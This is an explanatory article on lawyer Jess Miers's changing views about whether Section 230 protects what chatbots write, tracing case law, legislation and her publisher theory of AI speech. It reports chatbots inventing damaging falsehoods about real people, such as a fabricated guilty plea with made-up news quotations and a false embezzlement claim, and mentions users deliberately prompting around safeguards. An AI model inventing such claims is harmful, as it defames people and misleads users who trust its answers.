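# Jess Miers on Section 230 and Liability for Generative AI

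## Who Jess Miers is and what Section 230 does

Jess Miers is an American internet lawyer who teaches at the University of Akron School of Law in Ohio. She works mainly on Section 230, the 1996 US law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023), she argued that the law also covers what a chatbot writes. She withdrew that argument in a podcast conversation, Rozenshtein, DiResta and Miers's *Scaling Laws* (2025), because she had concluded that a chatbot's output is its developer's own speech. The change went against her sympathies, as she has "S230" tattooed on her wrist and still thinks AI developers need some kind of legal protection.

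### Career

Before turning to law, Miers earned a computer science degree at George Mason University and spent four years as a software engineer for a defense contractor in Northern Virginia, according to *Jess Miers*, a biography from the university's Center for Assurance Research and Engineering. Her training is relevant to her later views because her account of chatbot output draws on the technical literature about how developers build the models.

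Miers's adviser at Santa Clara University School of Law was Eric Goldman, a prominent scholar of internet law. In 2019 she interned at Twitter, where she worked on intermediary liability, the rules on when a company is liable for content it merely carries. According to Santa Clara University's *The Girl With the Tech Law Tattoo*, she studied other countries' rules to help Twitter handle removal requests, and the summer persuaded her that she belonged in policy work rather than at a law firm or in a corporate legal department. She also interned at TechFreedom, a technology policy nonprofit.

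Google hired Miers in 2020, while she was a student. She first helped product teams deal with legal demands to remove content, then moved to a policy team the following spring. In Digiday's *Meet the ‘absolutist’ with the Section 230 tattoo*, a profile from her Google years, she called herself "an absolutist when it comes to Section 230" and acknowledged that some people would see her as a "shill" for the platforms. The job seems to have strengthened her view. She reasoned that if moderation strained a company with Google's staff and money, it would be even harder for a start-up.

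Miers was at the trade association Chamber of Progress in August 2023 and May 2024, according to the dated bylines on her Techdirt posts, which run through *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* (2026). The bylines list her as a visiting assistant professor at Akron from July 2024 and as an assistant professor from June 2025. Several undated biographies still give the older titles.

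At Chamber of Progress she wrote amicus briefs, in which someone outside a lawsuit advises the court on the case's wider effects. Stanford Law School's *Jess Miers* adds that she helped build and lead the group's AI campaign, "Generate and Create". Technology companies fund the group, and these corporate partners have included Google and Amazon. University of Akron's *From Google and Amicus Briefs to UA* (2025) puts their number at more than 30. Miers wrote in July 2024, after she had left, that the partners have no vote or veto, which in her view made the group "relatively independent and agile". This differs from trade bodies whose members can block a position, but the partners can still stop paying, and they plainly benefit from broad protection for online services.

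### The statute and its tests

Section 230 grew out of two defamation cases. In 1991, a federal court in New York cleared the online service CompuServe of liability for a newsletter it carried without reviewing. Four years later, a New York state court treated Prodigy, a rival service, as the publisher of an anonymous post attacking a brokerage firm, because Prodigy screened its message boards for offensive material. Together, the rulings penalized a company for moderating its site. In a TEDx talk recounted by Digiday, Miers called the result a "moderator's dilemma," in which a service could either leave even the vilest posts alone or sanitize everything.

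Two members of the House, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230. Congress passed it as part of the Communications Decency Act, which was part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 (Cistulli, *Generative AI and Section 230*, 2025). Its central 26-word sentence bars anyone from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" (a website, an app, a search engine) as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider" (full text in Reason, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, 2026). When a user defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but not Meta. A separate provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. Exceptions to the law include federal criminal law, intellectual property and, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims.

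Courts have turned the 26 words into a checklist. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, the usual version comes from *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs and her work contact details, and strangers began calling and visiting her office. She asked Yahoo more than once to take the profiles down. An executive eventually promised to deal with them, but about two months passed without action, and Barnes sued.

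The court held that Section 230 defeats a claim when:

1. the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service;
2. the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker; and
3. the information came from another information content provider.

*Generative AI Will Break the Internet* (Ryan, 2024) organizes its account of the law around the same elements. Barnes lost on negligence. The court reasoned that publishers decide whether to take down a profile, so a duty to take it down treats Yahoo as a publisher. Her claim over the broken promise went forward because that duty came from what Yahoo's executive had told her. The case illustrates the law's drawbacks as well as how it works, since nobody doubted that Barnes had suffered a serious wrong.

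Most disputes over how Section 230 applies to new technology concern the words "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same content, and a service that is one of them has no protection for it. Wyden and Cox (2023) read their own statute as excluding anyone who creates or develops content, "even in part". But every website does something to the posts it displays, if only by choosing the layout, so a loose reading of "develop" would leave the law with nothing to protect.

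The Ninth Circuit dealt with this in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. To sign up, users had to select their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them from drop-down menus, and state their roommate preferences on the same points. The site then used the answers to decide which listings each user could find. Two fair housing groups sued, alleging that these practices broke housing discrimination laws.

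The court held that Section 230 protected Roommates.com for one part of its site but not another. Roommates.com had written the questions, required users to answer them to use the service, and built its search around the answers. It had therefore helped to develop whatever was unlawful in the resulting profiles, and Section 230 did not protect it for them. The site also had an open box for additional comments, where some users typed racial or religious preferences. Section 230 did protect Roommates.com for publishing those comments, because it had neither asked for such remarks nor encouraged them.

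The material contribution test follows from this. A service loses Section 230 protection when it contributes to what makes the content unlawful, but other contributions to the content don't remove the protection. The court gave the example of an editor handling a message that says a named person did *not* steal a work of art. An editor who corrects the spelling keeps the protection, but one who deletes the "not" makes the message defamatory and is responsible for it. Cistulli also lists a neutral tools test, under which a service can give all its users the same general-purpose tool, such as a blank text box, without becoming responsible if some use it unlawfully.

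### The value of an early dismissal

Miers defends Section 230 mainly because it can end a lawsuit early. Miers wrote in March 2025 that the law creates no new speech rights, because the First Amendment already protects a website's choices about what to carry. The law instead adds a procedural "fastlane". A defendant can file a motion to dismiss, a request to end the suit before anyone gathers evidence. The judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and decides whether they could support a claim. Under Section 230, the judge can often rule from the complaint alone, since it will show who wrote the disputed post.

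A First Amendment defense tends to take longer. According to Miers, judges are reluctant to rule on it based on the complaint alone, and they let the parties demand documents and question witnesses about whether a removal was really an editorial decision or whether the company was acting for the government. Legal bills can reach six or seven figures, which a large platform can pay, but a small one may settle or change its policy even if the suit is weak. Advocacy groups that would take a quick case for free cannot take on one that lasts for years.

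In May 2024, Miers published a list of five examples that included *Murphy v. Twitter*. Meghan Murphy, a feminist writer from Vancouver, repeatedly referred to transgender women as men on Twitter, which the site's hateful conduct policy then prohibited. Twitter suspended her, then banned her permanently in November 2018. She sued, alleging viewpoint discrimination and breach of contract, among other things. A California trial court dismissed the case on the pleadings, and a state appeals court upheld the dismissal in January 2021.

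Murphy's suit ended early because the answer to each *Barnes* question favored Twitter. Twitter runs an interactive computer service. Dropping a writer is a publisher's decision, so even Murphy's contract claim treated Twitter as a publisher. The tweets came from Murphy, who counts as "another" provider even though she was the plaintiff. The court therefore did not need to hear evidence on whether Twitter applied its policy evenly.

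Miers had studied such disputes before, in a 2021 article with Goldman on lawsuits over removed content and closed accounts. Goldman later commented on one of Miers's posts that they had found services are not liable for the removals they make. That finding fits her view that Section 230 does more to end lawsuits quickly than to change who wins them. So does a case she notes in her own list, a suit against the video site Vimeo over deleted videos promoting "conversion therapy". The appeals court's third revised opinion left Section 230 out, and Vimeo still won.

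Her account fits less well where a service leaves harmful content up. The First Amendment does not always protect a newspaper that prints a reader's defamatory letter, and without Section 230, a website that knew about a defamatory post and kept it online could be liable in many states. Critics who say Section 230 leaves injured people without a remedy usually have in mind these cases, in which the law changes who wins. A quick dismissal does not help a plaintiff like Barnes, whose complaint was sound on its facts.

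The later history of *Roommates.com*, though, supports Miers's point about delay. After losing most of its Section 230 protection, the company kept litigating, and in 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the housing laws do not apply to a person's choice of roommate. It had taken about eight years to establish that the site had broken no law.

The same court has since made the early exit less secure. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, it considered appeals by Meta and other companies in thousands of lawsuits over the design of social media and its effects on young people. Defendants normally can't appeal until the trial court has finished with a case. Those with an immunity from being sued at all can appeal earlier, because having to stand trial would defeat that immunity. According to Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026), Judge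 Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from suit, so the companies could not appeal yet.

In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Cope (2026) called the decision misguided and warned that it would hurt small services as well as large ones. The EFF also faulted the judges for passing over *Roommates.com*, where a larger panel of the same court had said that the law must spare websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles." In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, Masnick (2026) argued, in Miers's terms, that the law's real benefit was getting bogus cases thrown out at the earliest moment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which had backed the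 plaintiffs, welcomed the outcome but acknowledged in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the court avoided deciding whether Section 230 covers the claims.

Miers was pessimistic about the law even before the August ruling. In February 2026 she said, "I really think today that the spirit of Section 230 is dead" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The ruling is narrower than that, because a trial judge in the Ninth Circuit can still dismiss a suit at the outset, as the California court did with Murphy's. But a company that loses a motion to dismiss must now ordinarily go through evidence gathering, and perhaps a trial, before an appeals court will decide whether the judge got Section 230 wrong.

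## Whether Section 230 covers what a chatbot writes

A chatbot's developer can use Section 230 to end a lawsuit early only if the chatbot's words count as information that someone else provided. Miers argued in March 2023 that they do. Both men who wrote the law were among those who disagreed, and she now agrees with their interpretation of it.

### The 2023 argument

The question had come up at the Supreme Court a month earlier, in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Islamic State gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015, and her family sued Google because YouTube recommended the group's videos. At oral argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch used generative AI as a comparison. He said that a program that writes poetry or polemics does more than pick, choose, analyze or digest existing content, and he assumed that Section 230 would not protect the result. He was trying to work out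 where protection for recommendations ends, so his remark did not settle whether Section 230 covers chatbots.

Miers worried that the justices would issue a convoluted opinion and weaken the precedents she relied on. But in May 2023 the Court sent *Gonzalez* back to the lower court without interpreting Section 230, because it had just held in a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that similar allegations did not amount to aiding terrorism.

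Drawing on the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, Miers wrote in Techdirt that ChatGPT continues a text in a reasonable way, based on patterns in its training data. She argued that this made it "functionally akin" to a search engine or autocomplete, to both of which courts had already applied Section 230.

Miers cited *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* for search engines. Colin O'Kroley had searched his own name on Google and found a result that seemed to link him to a case of indecency with a child. Google's software had excerpted a list of Texas court cases, running the end of one entry into the start of the next, an unrelated case of O'Kroley's. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because the words came from the list. She cited *Obado v. Magedson* for autocomplete. In that case, a court reasoned that a damaging search suggestion shows only that other users and websites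 have connected the suggested word with the plaintiff's name.

Miers then argued that ChatGPT's output comes from the user, because ChatGPT writes nothing until someone types a prompt. On this view, the prompt box is like the open comments box on Roommates.com, and OpenAI did not encourage unlawful requests and had built guardrails to refuse them. Miers also argued that the output is "entirely composed of third-party information scraped from the web," which the model rearranges much as Google turns a web page into a snippet.

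Either claim would satisfy the statute if it were true, but the author is different in each. Miers ranked them in the comments under her article. A reader asked about a model that takes a pattern from one context, applies it in another and reaches a conclusion that nobody has published. She replied that the "remixing" argument "isn't the strongest," especially as courts were becoming reluctant to apply Section 230 to similar examples. She said the strongest argument was that the user who writes the query is the original content provider. She added "who knows" about what would happen if AI began to act without any human prompting.

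Miers also conceded in the article that Section 230's protection has limits. A company that hard-coded unlawful answers into its chatbot would probably lose protection. Courts had begun to allow claims over dangerous product design, as in *Lemmon v. Snap*, a suit over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. In *Henderson v. Public Data*, another appeals court had exposed services to liability for activities beyond a publisher's traditional editing.

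Miers also argued that many people building ChatGPT-like products were independent developers who could not afford repeated lawsuits. Without Section 230, she said, a user could deliberately prompt a model to give an unlawful answer and then sue over it, and companies might have less reason to build guardrails.

### The case against it

Miers was answering Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar who had written in Lawfare that Section 230 would not protect ChatGPT. He argued that a model that composes an answer co-creates it, or at least contributes materially to it, which makes the company an information content provider. He shared her fears about what would happen without that protection. In the passage Techdirt quotes, he predicted that companies would restrict their models, start-ups would struggle, and developers might have to offer different products in different states. They therefore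 disagreed about what Congress enacted in 1996, and a forecast of heavy legal bills doesn't help settle that question.

Cox told The Washington Post, in remarks that Reason quotes, that when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense." Courts need not defer to what legislators say about a law decades later, but the statute's words "in whole or in part" support his reading. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* notes that courts have stretched Section 230 to cover terrorist recruitment material and false dating profiles, but that a third party had produced the speech in each of those cases.

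Section 230 normally lets an injured person sue whoever wrote the post. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who studies free speech, wrote that protecting an AI company against claims over false statements its own software composed would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone." Treating the chatbot as the information content provider, a possibility discussed in Reason, would also leave that person without recourse, since nobody can collect damages from a program.

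Another reader, commenting on Miers's article, described an incident that shows the difficulty. A user asked ChatGPT what a certain man had been accused of, and the answer included a guilty plea. When the user pressed for details, ChatGPT made up quotations and attributed them to The Guardian, Reuters and The Washington Post. Prosecutors had never charged the man. If he sued OpenAI for defamation, OpenAI could argue under the third part of the *Barnes* test that the information came from another information content provider.

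The user can't be that provider, at least for the guilty plea, because he asked about accusations and never mentioned a plea. Nor can the people who wrote the training data, since none of them had reported one. Under the material contribution test, a court would look for whoever added what makes the answer unlawful. That is the plea, which first appeared in the model's output. The model is like the editor in *Roommates.com* who deletes the "not." *O'Kroley* doesn't help OpenAI either, because every word of Google's excerpt was on the Texas list.

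A different prompt could lead to a different legal result. If a user tells ChatGPT to write a news story saying that his neighbor pleaded guilty to fraud, the accusation comes from the user, and OpenAI can plausibly say that its software only supplied the prose. The argument Miers ranked highest works reasonably well here, but it doesn't cover a guilty plea that ChatGPT invents.

A German court has dealt with similar facts. Glyn Moody reported on Techdirt in July 2026 that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps. The software had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The Regional Court of Munich treated the summaries as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. German law has no Section 230, so the ruling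 carries no weight in an American court, but the judges rejected the comparison with ordinary search results on which Miers had relied.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) tried to settle the question by statute. The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would remove Section 230 as a defense for a service whenever the conduct behind a claim "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence." Its definition covered any system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from a person's prompts or data. The sponsors gave deepfakes as their main example in Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), and Hawley said victims "deserve their day in court."

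Miers objected that the definition was too broad and that the bill would reach well beyond chatbots. Chamber of Progress, then her employer, made the same objections that December in a joint letter to Senate leaders, which R Street Institute (2023) published. The American Civil Liberties Union and the EFF also signed the letter. The signatories cited Miers's article as the case for protecting generative AI, but acknowledged that supporters of Section 230 disagreed about it.

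According to the letter, the definition could cover predictive text, autocorrect and perhaps spell-checkers. It could also affect content moderation, because a site that used a model such as GPT-4 to flag posts might lose its main defense when a user sued over a removal, even if the model had generated no text. The bill preserved the separate protection for removals made in good faith, but good faith depends on evidence, so that protection rarely ends a case at the start.

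The signatories also imagined a musician who writes libelous lyrics and uses an AI tool to synthesize the singing. The musician is responsible for everything defamatory in the song, yet the bill would remove the toolmaker's protection. This is their best example because it shows that the bill dropped the material contribution test. A plaintiff would need to show only that the AI was involved in the conduct, even if the AI added nothing unlawful.

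They overstated the effect when they wrote that sites would become liable for virtually all content posted to them. The AI still had to be part of the conduct behind the claim, and a spell-checker has little to do with most defamatory posts. A plaintiff who got past Section 230 would still have to prove the case. But lawyers could have argued at length over what "involves" means, and Section 230's supporters value the law because it cuts such arguments short.

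On December 13, two days after the date of the letter, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, which blocked it (Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley’s Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023)). Cruz complained that the Commerce Committee had neither debated the bill nor heard testimony on it, according to the remarks transcribed in Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*. He was open to using liability against technology companies, but wanted a more targeted measure that would not hold back American AI firms in their race with China. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists the bill as dead.

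Hawley has since introduced another bill on the subject with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. A statement on the Senate Commerce Committee's website supports the bill, even though the statement's author thinks Section 230 already excludes the output of Claude or ChatGPT. The author worries that judges have read Section 230 broadly before and may do so again unless Congress makes the exclusion explicit.

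### The reversal

Miers gave up her position in stages. In an April 2024 social media thread, she claimed protection only for "some use cases" of generative AI. This narrower claim is easier to defend because it can cover a lie that a user dictates about his neighbor without covering a guilty plea that the chatbot invents.

By September 2025 she had abandoned the narrower claim too. On the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, she said that in 2023 she had not separated her legal analysis from the fact that she "wanted Section 230 to apply," and that she had been "willing to sort of find the argument." One reader had complained at the time that the article did not disclose her work for Chamber of Progress. She attributed the change to "growing and learning" as an academic and did not mention her employer.

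Her account of the technology had also changed. In 2023 she wrote that ChatGPT could not operate without human guidance, by which she chiefly meant guidance from the user. After reading computer science papers on how developers select training data and adjust a model's answers, she came to think that developers provided the important guidance. She told Reason in January 2026 that chatbots "don't merely 'remix' third-party content" and that their providers are "at least partial 'creators'" of the output. Partial creation is enough to forfeit Section 230, as Cox and Wyden had said all along. Reason had called her original argument persuasive in June 2023.

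Miers's reversal is sound even if one rejects her further view that developers resemble newspaper editors. Renée DiResta, the other guest on the podcast, objected that engineers are often surprised by what their models produce. That may matter to whether the output expresses the developer's views, but it matters much less to Section 230, because no one outside OpenAI supplied the guilty plea, even if it surprised the company.

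Miers had also lost confidence in Section 230. She said courts had "Swiss cheesed" it and she no longer knew what it covered. One of her examples was *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court treated a personalized video feed as TikTok's own expression, even though users had made the videos. A company that can lose protection by choosing which videos to show would be unlikely to keep it for sentences its software wrote. But other courts have rejected *Anderson*'s approach to feeds.

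### Generative AI in the courts

Courts have had few chances to rule on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output, because the parties have mostly argued over other issues. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many early chatbot cases centered on legal theories that do not depend on Section 230. A Florida judge let a suit over a teenager's death proceed on claims about a chatbot's design, and OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia under ordinary libel rules.

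The clearest ruling on generated text came in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about advertising. Investors had lost money in a scheme to inflate and then dump the shares of a Chinese education company. The scammers found them through Facebook and Instagram ads that led to WhatsApp investment groups, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The investors alleged that Meta's generative AI tools had produced the ads' text and images. In March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230.

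Seeborg imagined a scammer who asks Meta's tool for an ad that promises astronomical weekly returns. He reasoned that if the tool adds lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?", the scammer did not come up with that language, and "it was all Meta." This hypothetical goes further than the guilty plea example. Miers considered the user's prompt her best argument, and that argument was about as strong as it could be here because the scammer had asked for a fraudulent promise, but Meta still lost the motion.

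Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, called the reasoning unprecedented. They argued that an AI tool works the same way whatever the advertiser's purpose, so it deserves the protection that courts give to neutral tools. Miers had made much the same argument in 2023. The weakness in the comparison is that the AI tool writes the ad, whereas a neutral tool such as a blank text box leaves the writing to the advertiser.

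On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a parallel case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the ads. He held that the targeting tools were "content neutral on their own" (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*). Section 230 therefore protected Meta from liability for distributing fraudulent ads but, on the facts alleged, not from liability for writing them.

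*Bouck* has limited force as a precedent because Seeborg had to assume that the allegations were true, and his ruling does not bind other judges. He later dismissed the case, in June, because federal securities law overrode the investors' claims (Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*). Another test may come from three Tennessee teenagers who sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that its Grok chatbot had made sexual abuse images from photographs of them that a user supplied (Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

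On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. The case did not involve chatbots, but the holding applies to any company that raises the defense in that circuit. The opinion, available on FindLaw as *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, rests mainly on the statute's wording.

Meta had relied on a sentence that says "No cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that since the second half already bars liability, the first half must bar the lawsuit itself. The judges read the sentence as a rule about which law prevails, and thought Congress might have repeated itself to be safe. They noted that Congress has used "immune from suit" in other laws, including one on public health emergencies. Another federal appeals court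 had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

The EFF replied that courts should not treat words in a statute as superfluous. Masnick accused the judges of dismissing their own earlier opinions, several of which had described Section 230 as immunity from suit. The judges said that none of those cases had required a decision on early appeals. That is a fair reading of the precedents, but it doesn't address Masnick's concern about the cost of litigation. A trial judge can still permit an early appeal, but Meta had asked for permission at one stage of the litigation and the judge had refused.

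### A tailored immunity

Miers told Reason that she now thinks developers will eventually need "a new kind of immunity" designed for generative AI and its "mixed authorship dynamics," meaning that both the developer and the user shape the output. Goldman has said the two may be co-creators with "a hybrid status without clear legal precedent." As in 2023, Miers wants immunity because she fears that without it the market will shrink to a few companies the size of OpenAI and Meta.

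Miers has not said which claims the immunity would bar or whom an injured person could sue instead. Her one concrete suggestion is that it is "hard to justify" holding a company liable when it has put reasonable safeguards in place and a user deliberately gets around them. That would help a developer whose user tricked a chatbot into defaming a neighbor, but not in the case of the invented guilty plea, where the user had only asked a question.

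Liability protection that depends on reasonable safeguards would also take longer to establish in court. Whether a safeguard was reasonable depends on what the company tested, what it knew and what it could have done, and a judge can seldom learn that from a complaint. Chamber of Progress and its allies had raised the same problem with the good faith standard in the Hawley-Blumenthal debate. To preserve the early dismissals that Miers values in Section 230, Congress would need a condition that judges can check at the outset. After the August ruling, it would also have to write "immune from suit" into the law to give developers a right to appeal before trial.

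When Rozenshtein said on the podcast that Congress was unlikely to pass such a law, Miers agreed and called it "wishful thinking." She predicted that courts would instead either decide that chatbot output is not speech and let defective product claims proceed, or accept that it is speech and hold developers liable for it as publishers.

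## Whether chatbot output is the developer's speech, and who answers for harm

Miers wants courts to treat a chatbot's output as speech and its developer as the speaker. OpenAI would then have the First Amendment rights of a newspaper, and people could sue it as they can sue a newspaper. She accepts that liability, but she opposes the best-known lawsuits, in which parents blame a chatbot for a child's suicide.

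### The publisher theory

On the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Miers said that most legal scholars agree that chatbot output is speech and mainly disagree about whose speech it is. She says developers are "speaking as publishers," much like newspaper editors. She was then writing a law review article on the theory, but it doesn't seem to have come out yet, so the podcast is still her fullest account.

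The theory is based on what developers do at two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers decide what goes into the collection, how much of each kind to include, and when to train the model on it. Miers calls this "an entirely editorial process." In fine-tuning, they adjust the model's answers, often by training it on examples of good answers. If users might ask about climate change, she said, the developer decides in advance which answers are appropriate. She thinks this explains why Grok and ChatGPT answer the same question differently.

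An editor who prints other people's articles expresses a view by choosing which ones to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a social media company can do the same when it curates a feed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing separately, wondered whether this would still be true if the company left the decisions to an AI tool. Miers replies that people make decisions at every step, and that automation only moves them "further into the shadows."

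Others have made similar arguments. In a 2025 court brief, EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) stressed the human choices behind a chatbot's output. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) counts training data, alignment goals and guardrails as forms of editorial control. In *A Free Speech Dilemma*, Mwafulirwa (2026) argues that courts should decide each case on evidence, such as whether human prompts meaningfully shape the results. Mwafulirwa thinks the link to people "remains unbroken" for current chatbots, but this test would rarely let courts dismiss a case early.

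Miers also accuses courts of falling for the "Eliza effect." ELIZA was a 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements back into questions, and its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, saw how readily users attributed a mind to it. According to Miers, judges make the same mistake when they see a machine speaking and overlook the people who built it. Her main example is the 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but the judge in that case doubted that a chatbot's words were speech, which doesn't suggest that she attributed a mind to the machine. Miers's complaint that the judge overlooked the developers is more persuasive.

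### Speech without a speaker

Law professor Salib (2024) argues that chatbot output is nobody's protected speech. The chatbot has no constitutional rights, and the user who asks a question is not the author of the answer, just as an interviewer is not the author of an interviewee's reply. Developers build chatbots to produce almost anything, including opinions that no one at the company has considered or endorsed. Salib compares developers to parents, whose children's remarks are not the parents' own speech.

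The comparison is imperfect, since parents don't choose everything a child reads or sell access to the child's answers. Salib's argument is also weaker when the developer has picked a viewpoint on a subject like climate change and trained the model to give it, and stronger for an invented guilty plea, which no one at OpenAI chose. A newspaper editor can normally read a story before printing it, but a developer approves a general pattern of answers and never sees most of them.

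DiResta raised the related objection that models often surprise their own engineers and that developers want them to go beyond their training. Miers replied that independent computer scientists reject the idea that a model is a black box. She said that most hallucinations, the false statements a model makes up, "can be traced to very specific and precise design details." She added that companies have a reason to claim otherwise, because saying that nobody could have known what the model would write helps them in a defamation suit.

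Research on hallucinations partly supports her. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model trained to predict text will get some facts wrong even if its training data contains no errors. The hardest facts are those that follow no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, because a model cannot infer a date that rarely appeared in its training data. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates. Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know," but most of the tests developers use to judge their models give no credit for that answer, so a model scores better by guessing.

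As Miers says, rewarding a model for guessing is a design choice, and a developer might fairly have to answer for it. But even a developer that knows why its model invents birthdays has not chosen the dates the model gives. Her point about design is therefore better evidence that a company was careless than that it was expressing a view.

Daniel Lyons, a law professor, thinks free speech law doesn't require a human speaker. In AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, he calls the search for one a "misguided side quest" and relies on users' right to receive information. This avoids the problem of outputs that surprise their developer, because readers can still have an interest in them. Developers can still be sued under this approach. In *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, Lyons (2026) says the law can punish a chatbot's output when its content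 falls outside the First Amendment's protection.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot and became romantically attached to it. He had customized it to play Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in 2024, on the evening he last exchanged messages with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, and Google, which she said had helped develop it.

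On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims, including those for product liability and wrongful death (Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025)). Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage," as the Free Speech Center reported. In her view, the company had not explained why the words a language model strings together are speech.

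Miers and Kerry Smith, a law student, wrote that July that a federal judge had "concluded" that Character.AI's outputs "don't qualify as protected speech." That overstates the ruling. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that Judge Conway refused to treat the outputs as protected speech because the case was at an early stage, and that she let the design claims proceed without deciding that Character.AI is a product for every purpose. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her order.

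Miers and Smith worried more broadly that if AI-generated speech has no protection, officials who can't ban a message may ban the use of AI to make it. This concern is serious for satirists, but it doesn't depend on the publisher theory. A satirist who makes and posts an AI video is expressing a view, whether or not the software's developer is too.

In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits. He thought such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope, but also that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry."

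### The cost of being a publisher

A publisher's liability comes from tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as defamation and negligence. Miers thinks the claims that courts already hear against publishers suit chatbots better than the product design claims in *Garcia*. *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, gives an idea of how much this would cost developers.

In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money as the foundation's treasurer. The suit had nothing to do with Walters, and he had never been the treasurer. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

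Cason gave several independent reasons. A reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it and OpenAI told users that its answers could be wrong. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. He conceded that he had lost nothing.

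*The Listener's First Amendment* describes Cason as applying ordinary defamation law as though the output were a publisher's speech. The result suggests that Miers's theory would expose developers to less defamation liability than it first appears. Liability usually depends on what a publisher knew or should have known, and nobody at OpenAI had read the sentence about Walters. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault for releasing a model that it knew could make mistakes, but Cason thought this reasoning would make even a careful developer liable for every error.

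A private person whose employer believed a false answer would have a better case than Walters. So would someone who told OpenAI about the falsehood and then saw ChatGPT repeat it, since Walters never asked for a correction. Even though OpenAI won, the case took nearly two years.

### The Munich ruling

In the two publishers' case over Google's AI Overviews, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled more strictly on May 28, holding Google directly liable because the overview was "its own content attributable to it." German law normally treats a search engine as an "indirect interferer," which is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation.

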